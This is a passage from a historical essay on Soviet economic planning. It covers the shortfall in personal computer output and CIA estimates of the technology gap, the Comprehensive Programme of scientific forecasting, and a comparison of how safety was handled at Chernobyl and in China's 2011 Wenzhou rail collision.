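Factories made about 428,000 computers from 1986 through 1989, or 39 percent of the target with one year left. To meet the target, they would have had to make about 670,000 in 1990, almost three times as many as in 1989. Even if they had doubled their output again, they would have missed it by more than 200,000.

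They could not triple it. Officials had counted on a new factory in Kishinev that could make 500,000 a year, but builders never finished its first part, which was due in 1989. That year the government also cut all its production plans for personal computers deeply, according to Viktor Zakharov's (2023) Russian history of the industry, *Развитие отрасли массовой вычислительной техники в СССР в 1980-1990 гг*. Output still grew 26-fold in four years from a tiny start, but the industry met only 77 percent of its 1989 plan.

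### Why the machines were late and poor

The CIA's 1985 list of causes begins with the planned economy's slow response to changes in design or manufacturing, and also includes managers who met their quotas at the expense of quality. Zakharov gives an example of the second from 1986, when the electronics ministry raised output of its simplest personal computer, the DVK-1, which was so poor that customers would not take it. The ministry met its target by giving the machines to its own enterprises.

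Too many organisations were involved, and none could command the others. In 1987 the CIA counted four ministries developing and producing personal computers and 30 ministries making the components. The lead coordinating organisation was split among 17 bodies in Moscow. Zakharov reports that three Soviet models copied the same IBM computer but used different connectors, so customers could not exchange parts between them. The government set up a research consortium to coordinate the ministries, but the ministries usually ignored its proposals or treated them as interference. The consortium's staff had to draw the chart of their five-year plan by hand because they had no practical way to produce such a large one by computer.

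Managers also had little reason to take risks. In the 1970s the director of a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo began making computer-controlled tools without waiting for full approval. The plant became the most advanced of its kind in the country, but it lost 2 million roubles in incentive funds, and half its staff left. Customers had too little power to demand anything better. A mining company in Norilsk obtained Gosplan's approval for an automated accounting system, but the supplier refused the job and accepted it only after the two ministries reached an agreement more than a year later.

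The CIA lists nine causes without ranking them, including secrecy between institutes and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control over information. Of these, a shortage of parts, especially chips and disk drives, comes up most consistently across the plans. The shortage delayed the Ryads in 1973, and Zakharov blames it for missed personal computer targets in the late 1980s.

Buying a foreign factory did not necessarily help. A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan to make one kind of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were not good enough. The company itself stopped making that kind of memory in 1976.

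### How far behind, and how well analysts judged it

In 1985 the CIA estimated the American lead mainly by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products:

| Equipment | Approximate US lead (years) |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Minicomputers (16-bit) | 4–6 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
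| High-performance disk drives | About 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

Dates of first delivery understate the gap between countries, because a first delivery may be a single machine. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the American lead in mainframes. American and other non-communist firms shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. In 1987 the CIA raised its estimate of the American lead in software to ten years or more.

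In 1973 CIA analysts calculated that making 3,000 small Ryads a year would require at least 2 million square feet of assembly space for the central processors alone. That was equal to four plants the size of the one in Minsk, the country's largest, and nobody had seen new ones being built. The computers would also need 10,000 disk units a year, which Soviet industry was barely making. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would make only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. Four years later the CIA estimated that it had made 700. The forecast was therefore too low, perhaps by half, but the Soviets had hoped to make four to seven times as many as they did.

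The clearest mistake in the 1973 paper was about an older computer, the Minsk-32. The analysts expected its output to rise from 300 in 1972 to 900 in 1975, but by the end of 1975 the Minsk plant had stopped making it and switched to Ryads. They had taken the 1975 figure from a Soviet production schedule instead of relying on factory counts, as they had elsewhere. In 1977, their successors doubted that more than small numbers of second-generation Ryads would appear before 1980. This was a little too pessimistic, since customers had received at least the first machines of five models by the end of 1980.

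These comparisons mostly check the CIA's estimates against its own later ones. The agency had high confidence in its Ryad figures up to 1974, which were based on factory visits and emigrants' reports, but less in those for 1975. Soviet statistics on personal computers provide a more independent check. In 1985 the CIA expected factories to deliver only a few thousand of the main Soviet model that year, and the official figure for all models is 8,800. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had recently written that the country made only "dozens" a year, so the CIA's estimate seems to have been more accurate than his.

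Counting inputs had misled American analysts about the Soviet and Chinese bombs, because each country needed only a small amount of material and could hide its source. The method worked better for computers, because producing them in quantity takes large buildings and millions of chips, and their makers sometimes showed Western visitors around.

Factory counts alone do not show how many computers the country had. In the late 1980s the government allowed private cooperatives and joint ventures with foreign firms. Zakharov estimates that by early 1990 they and private individuals had sold 600,000 to 700,000 personal computers in the Soviet Union, many of them imported. Adding the 428,000 from official statistics gives 1 to 1.1 million, although the two figures may overlap because joint ventures also assembled some machines locally. The Soviet Union may therefore have acquired about as many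 personal computers as the plan had promised, but more than half came from sellers outside the plan.

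## The Soviet Comprehensive Programme of Scientific and Technical Progress

Soviet computer planners ran short of chips, disk drives and willing factories. A good forecast might have warned them of these shortages in time. From 1972 the Soviet Union had a large organisation whose job was to produce such forecasts. Its Comprehensive Programme covered the whole economy for 15 or 20 years ahead, and about 3,000 specialists worked on the last edition.

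### How forecasting became official

In the 1920s, when Soviet economists were debating the first five-year plan, Vladimir Bazarov proposed that the plan should be partly a forecast. He argued that new inventions would keep arriving, so planners should not try to fix every goal and method in detail. This view was dangerous under Stalin, when the leadership set the goals and experts had only to find ways of meeting them.

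Andersson and Rindzevičiūtė (2012), in *The political life of prediction*, describe how the idea came back after Stalin's death. The government lifted its ban on cybernetics in the late 1950s, and Soviet scientists began borrowing American forecasting methods. One was the Delphi method, developed at RAND, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In spring 1966, when Alexei Kosygin was premier, a Party congress endorsed forecasting as a way to make planning more scientific.

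Officials were careful to explain that the forecast would not compete with the plan. In *Trajectories of the Future*, the American translation of a 1968 Moscow booklet, Gvishiani and Lisichkin (1972) called forecasting a necessary stage before planning. They also wanted forecasters to trace the effects of a plan's decisions beyond its five years. They criticised most existing methods for relying on past experience even where conditions had changed.

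Kurakov (1968), in *Forecasting Scientific and Technical Progress*, wrote that existing knowledge was "clearly insufficient" for a forecast 15 to 20 years ahead, because economists did not know enough about what made productivity and national income grow or how new technology affected production.

In the early 1970s the leadership also broke up the most independent groups of forecasters. Officials closed the Soviet Association for Scientific Prognosis, which had brought together hundreds of scientists from different fields. The institute that did much of the social forecasting lost its director and about three-quarters of its staff. One historian suspects that the leadership had come to distrust forecasting because Czech forecasters were prominent in the Prague Spring, the 1968 reform movement that Soviet troops crushed. Andersson and Rindzevičiūtė think quarrels inside the Soviet institutes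 mattered too.

Some of the displaced forecasters moved to the State Committee for Science and Technology and others to Gosplan. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, the best-known Soviet forecaster and a committed Party member, later wrote that the committee was incapable of meaningful research and that Gosplan hardly needed social forecasts. Gvishiani admitted in his memoirs that senior officials disliked the idea that the country's future was open. By 1972 the bodies that prepared the plans also controlled most forecasting.

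### Four editions

In August 1972 the Party and government ordered work on a long-term plan, and the first Comprehensive Programme followed. Semenov (2026), in *The lost experience of forecasting and strategic planning*, lists four editions, for 1976–1990, 1981–2000, 1986–2005 and 1991–2010. A decree of July 1979 set the programme's length at twenty years, divided into five-year periods. The Academy of Sciences and the State Committee had to deliver each edition at least two years before the next five-year plan began, then revise it and extend it by five years for the plan after that.

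Under this schedule, three editions covered 1990, so a reader with all of them could easily have checked the forecasters by seeing how their forecast for that year changed as it came closer. But officials stamped the volumes "For Official Use Only", and few people could read even one.

The fourth edition consisted of about 60 small volumes, totalling about 6,000 pages. Its main sections covered science, technology in the economy, social and economic problems, the regions, and the world economy. Each section had its own commission and a leading research institute, and about fifty other commissions wrote appendices on particular problems and republics. The specialists came from hundreds of organisations, and their institutes included the work in their own research plans.

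### From expert opinion to an optimisation model

Gvishiani described the method while the third edition was being prepared. For the second edition, a council under the Academy and the State Committee had directed committees on 27 subjects, 16 technical and 11 social or economic. Nearly 2,000 people took part. They started with hundreds of separate forecasts and engineering studies, which the committees corrected and reconciled.

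The committees looked at current trends and existing scientific ideas, and estimated what the economy would gain from using them. They also worked in the other direction, starting with what the economy would need and asking which technologies could provide it. This second approach could reveal a need that no laboratory was working on.

This produced far more candidate technologies than anyone could compare in detail. For the third edition, planners therefore intended to group similar technologies and shorten each group using Delphi rounds and estimates of economic efficiency. They would drop technologies that were not ready for industry and merge some of the others.

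The survivors went into a mathematical model of the economy with three parts: the new technologies, the older ones they might replace, and the existing stock of old equipment. A computer would then choose how intensively to use each technology so as to get the highest value of some overall measure of the country's goals, without using more resources than the country had. If the best solution did not use a technology at all, the planners counted it as useless. To value any other technology, they solved the problem again without it and subtracted:

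contribution of a technology = best result with it − best result without it

Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of coal and 100 workers. An old process needs 2 tonnes and 1 worker for each unit of output, and a new one needs 1 tonne and 2 workers. Either process alone can make 50 units, at which point the old one runs out of coal and the new one runs out of workers. If the country uses both, it can make about 33 units with each, or 67 in total. Adding the new process therefore raises output by about 17 units, a gain that an official who compared only the two separate totals would miss.

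The planners could also calculate how much a useless technology would have to improve to be worth using, which is more useful to a research manager than a simple rejection. If a third process needed 3 tonnes of coal and 2 workers, a country with only the old process would never use it. It would become worth using once its coal consumption fell below 2 tonnes.

The model's results depended on the quality of its data, and much of the data described machines that did not yet exist. Gvishiani acknowledged that a more detailed model gave more reliable results but needed data that were harder to collect. Secrecy made collecting them much harder still. According to Rindzevičiūtė's *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union*, forecasters at Gosplan wanted statistics to circulate freely, but the rules kept them from moving between branches of the economy. Even forecasts for a single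 branch were flawed, because forecasters could not see what connected branches were doing. In the example, a forecaster who knew about the new process but not the coal shortage would miss the process's main advantage.

Gvishiani said that the software was ready and that planners would use the results in the edition for 1986–2005. This statement of intent does not show how much the model influenced the final text. Semenov found that scholars have described how the specialists prepared the programme but not what Gosplan's staff did with it afterwards.

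### A grade for adoption

Gvishiani's self-assessment is one of the few accounts of what happened to the recommendations. He reported that two-thirds of the proposed measures had entered the plans, but he did not define a measure or explain what counted as taking one into account.

Even under a strict definition, the score would probably overstate the committees' influence on the plans. They drew their members from more than 500 research and design organisations, many of them belonging to the ministries that would carry out the plans. The ministries presumably already intended to do some of what the committees recommended, so finding those recommendations in the plans does not show that the committees influenced them.

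Ministries also failed to fully carry out many of the measures in their plans. *Effectiveness of State Science and Technology Policy in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) cites a secret report from the Party archives on technology for 1971–75, which Gosplan, the Academy and the State Committee sent to the leadership in February 1968. According to the report, ministries had fully completed only 70 to 75 percent of the measures in their plans for new technology over the previous three years. If they completed the same share of the Comprehensive Programme measures that entered their plans, they would have carried out about half of all the measures it recommended (two-thirds of 70 to 75 percent). This is only an illustration, since the completion figures are from the 1960s, but it shows how much a grade based on adoption can overstate a forecast's success.

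Better measures were available, such as the share of output made up of newly introduced products. Soviet statisticians calculated that this share was 9.3 percent in nine machine-building ministries in 1967, up from 8.5 percent in 1965. Gvishiani could have reported whether it rose after the first edition. Instead he listed several new programmes on manual labour, energy use, metals and specialisation in engineering, which work on the Comprehensive Programme had prompted.

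### Checking the forecasts

Gvishiani's list of priorities includes few dates that can be checked. Electronics was to provide automation and data transmission, and he hoped that nuclear fusion research would greatly ease the energy problem. He thought the country could hardly make up for its growing oil shortage without an efficient way to make liquid fuel from coal.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had neither a fusion power station nor a large industry making liquid fuel from coal. Gvishiani gave no deadline for fusion, so the lack of a power station does not show that the forecast was wrong. His claim about coal was more definite, but world oil prices collapsed in 1986, which weakened the case for an expensive substitute. Electronics did badly by the state's own standard, as the shortfall in personal computers showed.

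The secret report of February 1968 is easier to score because it contains numbers and years. Employees of the same three bodies that later shared responsibility for the Comprehensive Programme wrote it. The results for computers in this table are American estimates.

| Forecast made in February 1968 | Result |
|---|---|
| About 6,000 computers in use by the end of 1970 | About 7,000 |
| Ryad computers in series production by 1973 | Smaller models from late 1972; the two largest still in development in 1975 |
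| About 3,000 computers made a year by 1975 | About 700 Ryads, plus an unknown number of other models |
| 12 million kilowatts of nuclear power by 1975 | Less than half of that; reached around 1980 |

The forecasts for the next few years were roughly right, while the nuclear forecast, made seven years ahead, was badly wrong. Four forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but the nearer ones were plausibly easier because the machines in use by 1970 would come mostly from existing factories, whereas the targets for 1975 depended on construction that had barely started. The computer forecast came with a warning that it depended on how quickly the state built and re-equipped factories, and on whether it provided the money in time. The later programme was conditional in the same way.

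In one pessimistic forecast, the report predicted that the Soviet Union would be far behind the United States in computers in 1976 and that the gap in absolute numbers would widen until then. This was not hard to foresee, since Soviet factories had made 600 computers in 1967 and American factories had made 15,000.

In 1971, Rakovsky of Gosplan led the public to expect 12,000 to 15,000 third-generation computers over the five years. That was more than the roughly 10,000 computers of all kinds that factories would make if annual output rose steadily to 3,000 by 1975. Planners may have become more optimistic since 1968, which would have put their forecasts further from the actual result.

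### What the leaders knew

In March 1968 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, told its general assembly that five-year plans should also prepare for what came after them. In October he sent the Party leadership a much blunter memorandum. *Evolution of State Scientific and Technical Policy in USSR in Late 1960s* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2024) describes it. Keldysh reported that the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, and that Soviet printers, storage devices and other peripherals were seven to eight years behind the best foreign models. The country relied heavily on imports for advanced scientific instruments.

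Keldysh also complained that the ministries regularly failed to fulfil their plans for new technology. In another document he reported that Soviet instrument-making was 15 to 20 years behind America's, and that the responsible ministry had not put a single design from the Academy's bureaus into production between 1965 and 1968. He thought excessive secrecy was holding back civilian industry, because officials restricted access to military components that the Americans had already developed.

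Kurakov's article appeared in a Soviet philosophy journal the same month. He reported that American growth had risen from 2.5 percent a year in the 1950s to 4.5 percent in the early 1960s, against about 6.6 percent for the Soviet Union. By these figures, the Soviet Union was still catching up. Kurakov also published a table with an index of the knowledge each country used in production, though he said it was not meant for comparing the two countries. He calculated the index by dividing national income by the capital needed to produce each rouble of it, and for 1962 he got 83.5 for the Soviet Union and 222 for the United States.

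His caution was partly justified, because he had poor data on American capital. But Soviet officials also restricted comparisons that rested on good public data. In June 1968 three economists at an Academy institute sent the Party a study of technology in capitalist countries. It was marked "Secret", although it used official Western statistics and figures from international organisations, most of which were available in American libraries. Soviet engineers, who might have learned from the comparison, could not read it.

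*Разработка стратегии ускорения научно-технического развития СССР на рубеже 1960–1970-х гг* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), a study of Soviet efforts to speed up technical development, discusses a secret report of March 1971 in which the heads of Gosplan and the State Committee gave the leadership a further warning. They reported that 38.4 percent of industrial workers still worked by hand in 1969 and urged the leadership to buy more foreign licences. Planners expected new technology and better management to free more than 5.3 million industrial workers between 1971 and 1975. In 1982 Gvishiani was still reporting that the country needed a special programme to mechanise manual labour.

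After a trial of automated management in the Tatar oilfields went badly, the oil minister got around the lag by buying a powerful American computer for 2.3 million dollars in 1971 and connecting it to 23 oil-producing organisations.

Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that Soviet leaders had all the information they needed but took only partial measures, because of old habits, lobbying by ministries, incompetence, and a belief that growing income from natural resources would pay for modernisation. This is a fairly strong argument against the idea that Soviet technology lagged because scientists hid the truth from their superiors. However, the declassified papers date from 1967 to 1971, just before the Comprehensive Programme began, so they do not show whether its commissions were equally frank.

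According to Rindzevičiūtė, forecasters sent the government secret reports that gave a bleak outlook for the economy, natural resources and the environment. She argues that these forecasts slowly weakened the regime from within because they showed how badly officials made decisions through informal bargaining. If she is right, forecasting had a considerable effect on the Soviet state, but not the one the Party congress of 1966 had intended.

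### The last edition and its judges

The fourth edition, written in the late 1980s during Gorbachev's reforms, divided its twenty-year period into two stages. In the first, lasting until 1996 or 2000 depending on how energetically the reforms went, the country would save labour, energy and materials. In the second, it would build a new economic core around electronics, computers, instruments, new materials and biotechnology.

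They also considered alternative paths. One put investment first. Another put living standards first, and they made it their main variant. In the introductory volume, published in 1988, they wrote that there was practically no realistic alternative to some version of this path. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, during the first year the programme covered.

Few people expected the collapse so soon, so it would be harsh to condemn the forecasters for missing it. Their certainty is harder to excuse. They had different scenarios, but the Soviet state survived to carry out the programme in all of them. Semenov calls the statement irresponsible boasting, typical of the period.

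He otherwise admires the programme, arguing that it was serious scientific work, that it included calculations of the resources its proposals needed, and that the government had a real use for the results. He compares it favourably with recent Russian strategies, which he says the state hands to contractors who are better at writing than at research. His main objection is to the secrecy. He thinks officials lost much of the value of an enormous piece of work by keeping the volumes from a million researchers, a million engineers and most managers.

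Semenov wants Russia to revive this kind of forecasting now that Western sanctions have isolated the country, so he has a reason to stress the programme's strengths. He also argues that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to say whether the planned modernisation would have succeeded. This is fair for the last edition, which the government never began to carry out, but not for the first, which covered the fifteen years to 1990. The careful procedure he describes is evidence of effort, but testing the forecasts would require comparing the first edition with the economy of 1990.

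According to Semenov's summary, Western scholars judged the Comprehensive Programme much less favourably, finding that it did not modernise the Soviet economy or its system for turning research into products. The economist Joseph Berliner, for example, examined planning, finance and decisions in Soviet factories in 1976 and blamed weak incentives to innovate. Other scholars blamed central planning, military priorities and industry's lack of interest in new ideas.

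But none of these scholars studied the programme specifically, and the economist Eugène Zaleski had reached similar conclusions about Soviet innovation in 1969, before the programme existed. Their work is good evidence that the programme failed to fix the problems they had already identified. It is much weaker evidence of whether the forecasts were accurate, because a ministry that gained nothing from innovation could ignore an accurate forecast as easily as a poor one.

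## Safety under output targets: Chernobyl and the Wenzhou train collision

A Soviet ministry could ignore a sound forecast without much harm to itself, because nobody could prove what the country had missed. Ignoring a warning about a nuclear reactor was more dangerous. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, after a decade of warnings about its design. On 23 July 2011 a Chinese high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, and investigators blamed signalling equipment that the railway ministry should not have approved. Both states had published demanding growth targets, but foreigners reading them would have learned almost nothing about the risks.

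### Soviet nuclear targets

Most Soviet factories were in the west, and most of the remaining fuel was in the east. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fuel moving west made up about 40 percent of Soviet rail freight in the early 1980s. Planners therefore wanted nuclear power to provide most of the additional electricity in the European part of the country.

| End of year | Planned capacity (megawatts) | Achieved | Share of target |
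|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 18,400 | 13,460 | 73% |
| 1985 | about 38,000 | 28,300 | 74% |
| 1990 | about 60,000 | about 33,000 | 55% |

The 1980 figures come from *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry* (1981) by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress. The last figure is an estimate based on *The USSR nuclear power*, by specialists at the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading reactor laboratory. The paper reports that capacity grew by only 5,000 megawatts in the five years after Chernobyl.

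Soviet nuclear capacity nearly tripled in the late 1970s and doubled again by 1985, but it still missed the 1980 and 1985 targets. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), the 1990 target was out of reach even before the accident because factories delivered components late and builders fell behind. The agency had expected about 50,000 megawatts by 1990 and lowered this only to 48,000 because of the accident, which was still about 15,000 too high. It had also predicted that public opposition would have little effect, but in the freer politics of the late 1980s local protests stopped several stations, including a reactor at Gorky that the agency had expected to be running by 1990.

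These targets covered capacity, electricity and completed reactors. The state had separate safety rules, but its officials spoke as if safety were already settled. In 1971 Andronik Petrosyants, who chaired the state committee for atomic energy, said that nuclear stations were no more dangerous than other industrial plants and could be built inside large cities. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Soviet press blamed the accident on private firms that cared only about profit.

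### The design weakness of the RBMK

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. In 1966 the government planned to have 8,000 megawatts of RBMK capacity by 1977. When designers compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked last on engineering and cost. The ministries initially chose a gas-cooled reactor, but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. Ordinary factories could make its parts, whereas the main alternative in the Soviet programme, the VVER, needed a large steel pressure vessel from a specialised plant. The choice helped planners add capacity quickly.

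A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and release more neutrons. Neutrons split uranium more efficiently when they are slowed down. In a VVER, as in most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water mainly carries off heat and absorbs some neutrons. If more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction speeds up, which makes more heat and still more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, after their term for steam bubbles, "voids".

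The danger grew as the fuel aged. To get more energy from each load of fuel, designers let operators gradually remove the fixed absorbers that had held the reaction back. The designers also misjudged what would happen if the reactor lost its water. When a reactor's tendency to speed up passes a certain threshold, its power rises too fast for machinery to control. The designers calculated that a loss of water would take the reactor to about twice this threshold, after which it would shut itself down. Later calculations gave about five times the threshold, with no shutdown.

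The control rods had a separate fault. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods of absorbing material into the core, and each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod could slow it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Pressing the emergency button with nearly all the rods raised could therefore cause a power surge.

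### The accident at Leningrad

The first RBMK, at a power station near Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct it mostly from memoirs. The night shift was taking one of two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, then began to build up and suppress the reaction. The shift could either leave the reactor shut down for a day or more or try to restart it at once.

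The crew restarted the reactor. A stoppage of only two hours could put output more than a million kilowatt-hours below plan, and they feared losing their bonuses. To overcome the xenon in the core, they pulled out nearly all the control rods, against the rules. Only a small part of the core became active again, and it overheated until a fuel channel burst. About a hundred fuel assemblies had to be removed. Radioactive material escaped, but nobody warned the people living nearby.

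Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on that shift, blames Mikhail Karrask, the colleague at the controls, and points out that other operators had often run the same reactor at low power without an accident. Karrask thought the crew deserved medals for preventing something worse. Abakumov is probably right that the crew broke the rules, but a reactor that depended on operators following them so strictly was a poor design for a country that paid operators for output.

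The station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive successor to the directorate that had built the bomb. The ministry ran its own investigation of the accident. The Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but its representatives could neither join the inquiry nor read its papers. An engineer from Chernobyl who was training at Leningrad asked to see the control-room log the next day, but the director had forbidden staff to share it. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one channel.

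Some of the people who designed the reactor understood more. In 1976 a commission of the same ministry discussed the effect of steam on the reaction, and the Kurchatov Institute asked for a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one before 1986. Officials added a rule that operators must shut down the reactor if the control rods left in the core fell below the equivalent of 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl and later went to prison for it, complained in Nuclear Engineering International that operators thought the limit was meant to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that their emergency shutdown depended on it. He had an interest in playing down his own mistakes, but other evidence supports him on this point.

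On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Council of Ministers approved the design of two more RBMKs at Chernobyl, including the reactor that later exploded.

Engineers discovered the control rod fault in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the new fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute warned the designers in writing that December. The chief design organisation told all the RBMK stations that it would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but never imposed the limit.

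### Two accounts of Chernobyl

The fourth reactor had entered service in December 1983 without an important safety test, which was meant to show whether a turbine slowing down after a power failure could drive the cooling pumps for long enough. Tests on the third reactor in 1982 had shown that it could not, and engineers tried modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. When they tested the fourth reactor in April 1986, the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours with its emergency cooling switched off. During the night its power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew most of the control rods but could raise it to only about 200 megawatts of heat, short of the 700 that the test procedure required. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

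In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident was caused by an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. The agency's safety advisory panel, INSAG, found this plausible and based its first report on it. The Soviet scientists acknowledged the reactor's positive void effect, as Western analysts noted in the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they did not mention the control rods, although the Soviet government commission already had reports on the reactor's defects by early June. Outsiders relied on this account for some time. In June 1987 the CIA still listed switching off the emergency shutdown system among the operators' errors, though it added that American experts suspected the attempted shutdown had made the surge worse.

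The panel revised its view in INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It relied on new calculations and two Soviet reports, one by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg that had started work in 1990. Several of the operators' supposed violations had in fact been permitted. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The operators had also been allowed to disable the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. The panel had previously thought this shutdown would have saved the reactor.

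INSAG still faulted the operators. They had left too few rods in the core, and the panel judged it most reprehensible that they had changed the test on the spot while the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. The panel called the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but said nobody knew for certain what began the surge. Its main change was to give much more weight to the reactor's design and to the system that had approved it.

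The Shteynberg commission listed many breaches of the state's safety rules. The designers should have reported each breach and obtained permission for it, but their documents listed none. Until 1984 the body that was supposed to check them was a division of the ministry that designed the reactor. The commission also found that staff incentives still favoured planned output over safety when the two conflicted.

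### China's high-speed railway

China's cabinet approved a long-term railway plan in 2004 with a target of 12,000 kilometres of fast passenger lines by 2020, and raised it to 16,000 in 2008. Liu Zhijun, the railway minister, wanted to build much faster, and his ministry spoke of reaching 13,000 kilometres by 2012. The ministry built the lines, ran the trains, approved the equipment and supervised safety. In February 2011 the Party removed Liu for corruption. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, announced in April that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour.

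Three months later lightning struck the line near Wenzhou. It blew a fuse in the signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station, which kept transmitting information from before the failure and so showed a section of track as empty when a train was on it. The lightning had also damaged the track circuits, so the train there had stopped automatically, and its driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. The signals let the next train continue. It hit the first one at 99 kilometres an hour, carriages fell from a viaduct, and forty people died.

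The cabinet's inquiry reported on 28 December 2011, after missing its September deadline. It found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment, which a state-owned company had developed without adequate testing. When the equipment failed, it could show a green signal instead of the red that safety requires. The ministry had broken its own procedures in choosing and approving the equipment, and the investigators criticised it for putting construction speed ahead of safety. They also found that railway staff had responded badly to the fault, and that a better response might have prevented the collision or reduced the harm. The inquiry held 54 people responsible, including Liu.

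In August 2011 the cabinet lowered speeds across the network, suspended approval of new railway projects and ordered safety checks. Investment in railways fell from about 840 billion yuan in 2010 to about 590 billion in 2011. In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. A new state company took over the trains and the building programme, and a separate administration took over safety supervision.

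These changes had other causes besides the collision. The ministry owed about 2 trillion yuan, banks had become reluctant to lend to it, and Liu's corruption case had discredited it. Sheng had already cut speeds in April, before the collision, which high speed did not cause. He also became the new company's first head, so there was considerable continuity with the old ministry.

The pause was short. At the end of 2012 China had about 9,400 kilometres of high-speed line, well short of Liu's 13,000. But the network passed the official 2020 target of 16,000 in 2014 and reached nearly 38,000 by the end of 2020. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017. The Wenzhou collision was a poor reason to expect China to miss its long-term target, whereas Chernobyl came before a lasting collapse in Soviet nuclear construction.

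### Where the two systems differed

Neither state had a target that could have revealed the fault before the accident. Soviet planners had rules that engineers could check, but did not report compliance alongside megawatts. China's five-year plans did include a safety target, which for 2006–2010 was a 35 percent cut in workplace accident deaths per unit of economic output. That rate counts deaths after they happen, mostly in places such as mines, so it could fall steadily while the railway installed untested signals. A better indicator would have been the share of safety equipment that outside engineers had tested. Chinese promises on AI safety raise the same problem of finding something to measure before an accident.

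Warnings about the Soviet reactors did reach senior people. The chief designers and the leading reactor laboratory knew the dangers of the steam effect and the control rods, and a national council considered partial improvements to the reactors in December 1984. But the warnings were not passed between ministries or on to the operators, and senior officials had little reason to stop a programme that the plan required them to expand. In China, a retired senior railway engineer, Zhou Yimin, told a newspaper in June 2011 that Liu's trains had reached their speeds by using up the safety margin. He could speak more freely because Liu had been removed from office. But his warning was about speed, and no earlier accident with the Wenzhou signals comparable to the one at Leningrad is publicly known.

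The public had more influence in China, at least at first. Passengers posted messages from the wrecked train, and millions of people discussed the collision online. They were especially angry that workers had broken up and buried part of a carriage at the site. Within five days the head of the regional railway bureau publicly admitted that the signals had a design flaw. Public pressure forced Premier Wen Jiabao to visit the site and promise an open investigation. Censors then ordered newspapers to cut back their coverage, and some editors pulled pages they had already prepared. The Soviet government acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after the explosion, once a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Soviet citizens could press effectively for answers only later, as censorship weakened, and by then they could also stop power stations.

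The Soviet state modified its reactors much faster than it corrected its public account of the accident. Within weeks of the explosion it announced extra absorbers, stricter limits on the control rods and other changes, and it later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. But a Soviet commission did not publicly contradict the 1986 account until 1991, when the reactors had been running again for years. After the Wenzhou collision, China took five months to publish an official account, which blamed both the equipment and the ministry. It set up a separate safety administration more than a year after that.

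### Accidents in market economies

Private companies also put schedules before safety. In 2005 a commuter train near Osaka took a bend at 116 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 70, and 107 people died, including the driver. He was less than two minutes late and worked for a privatised company that humiliated drivers for delays. Governments in market economies have also withheld information about accidents. After a fire in a British plutonium reactor at Windscale in 1957, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report, and the public did not see it for thirty years. The United States made the mistake of having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974.

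The closest parallel to Leningrad happened in the United States. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They caught the mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned his colleagues in writing that it could happen again, but the company did not pass the warning to other operators. Eighteen months later the same sequence led to the meltdown of another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island.

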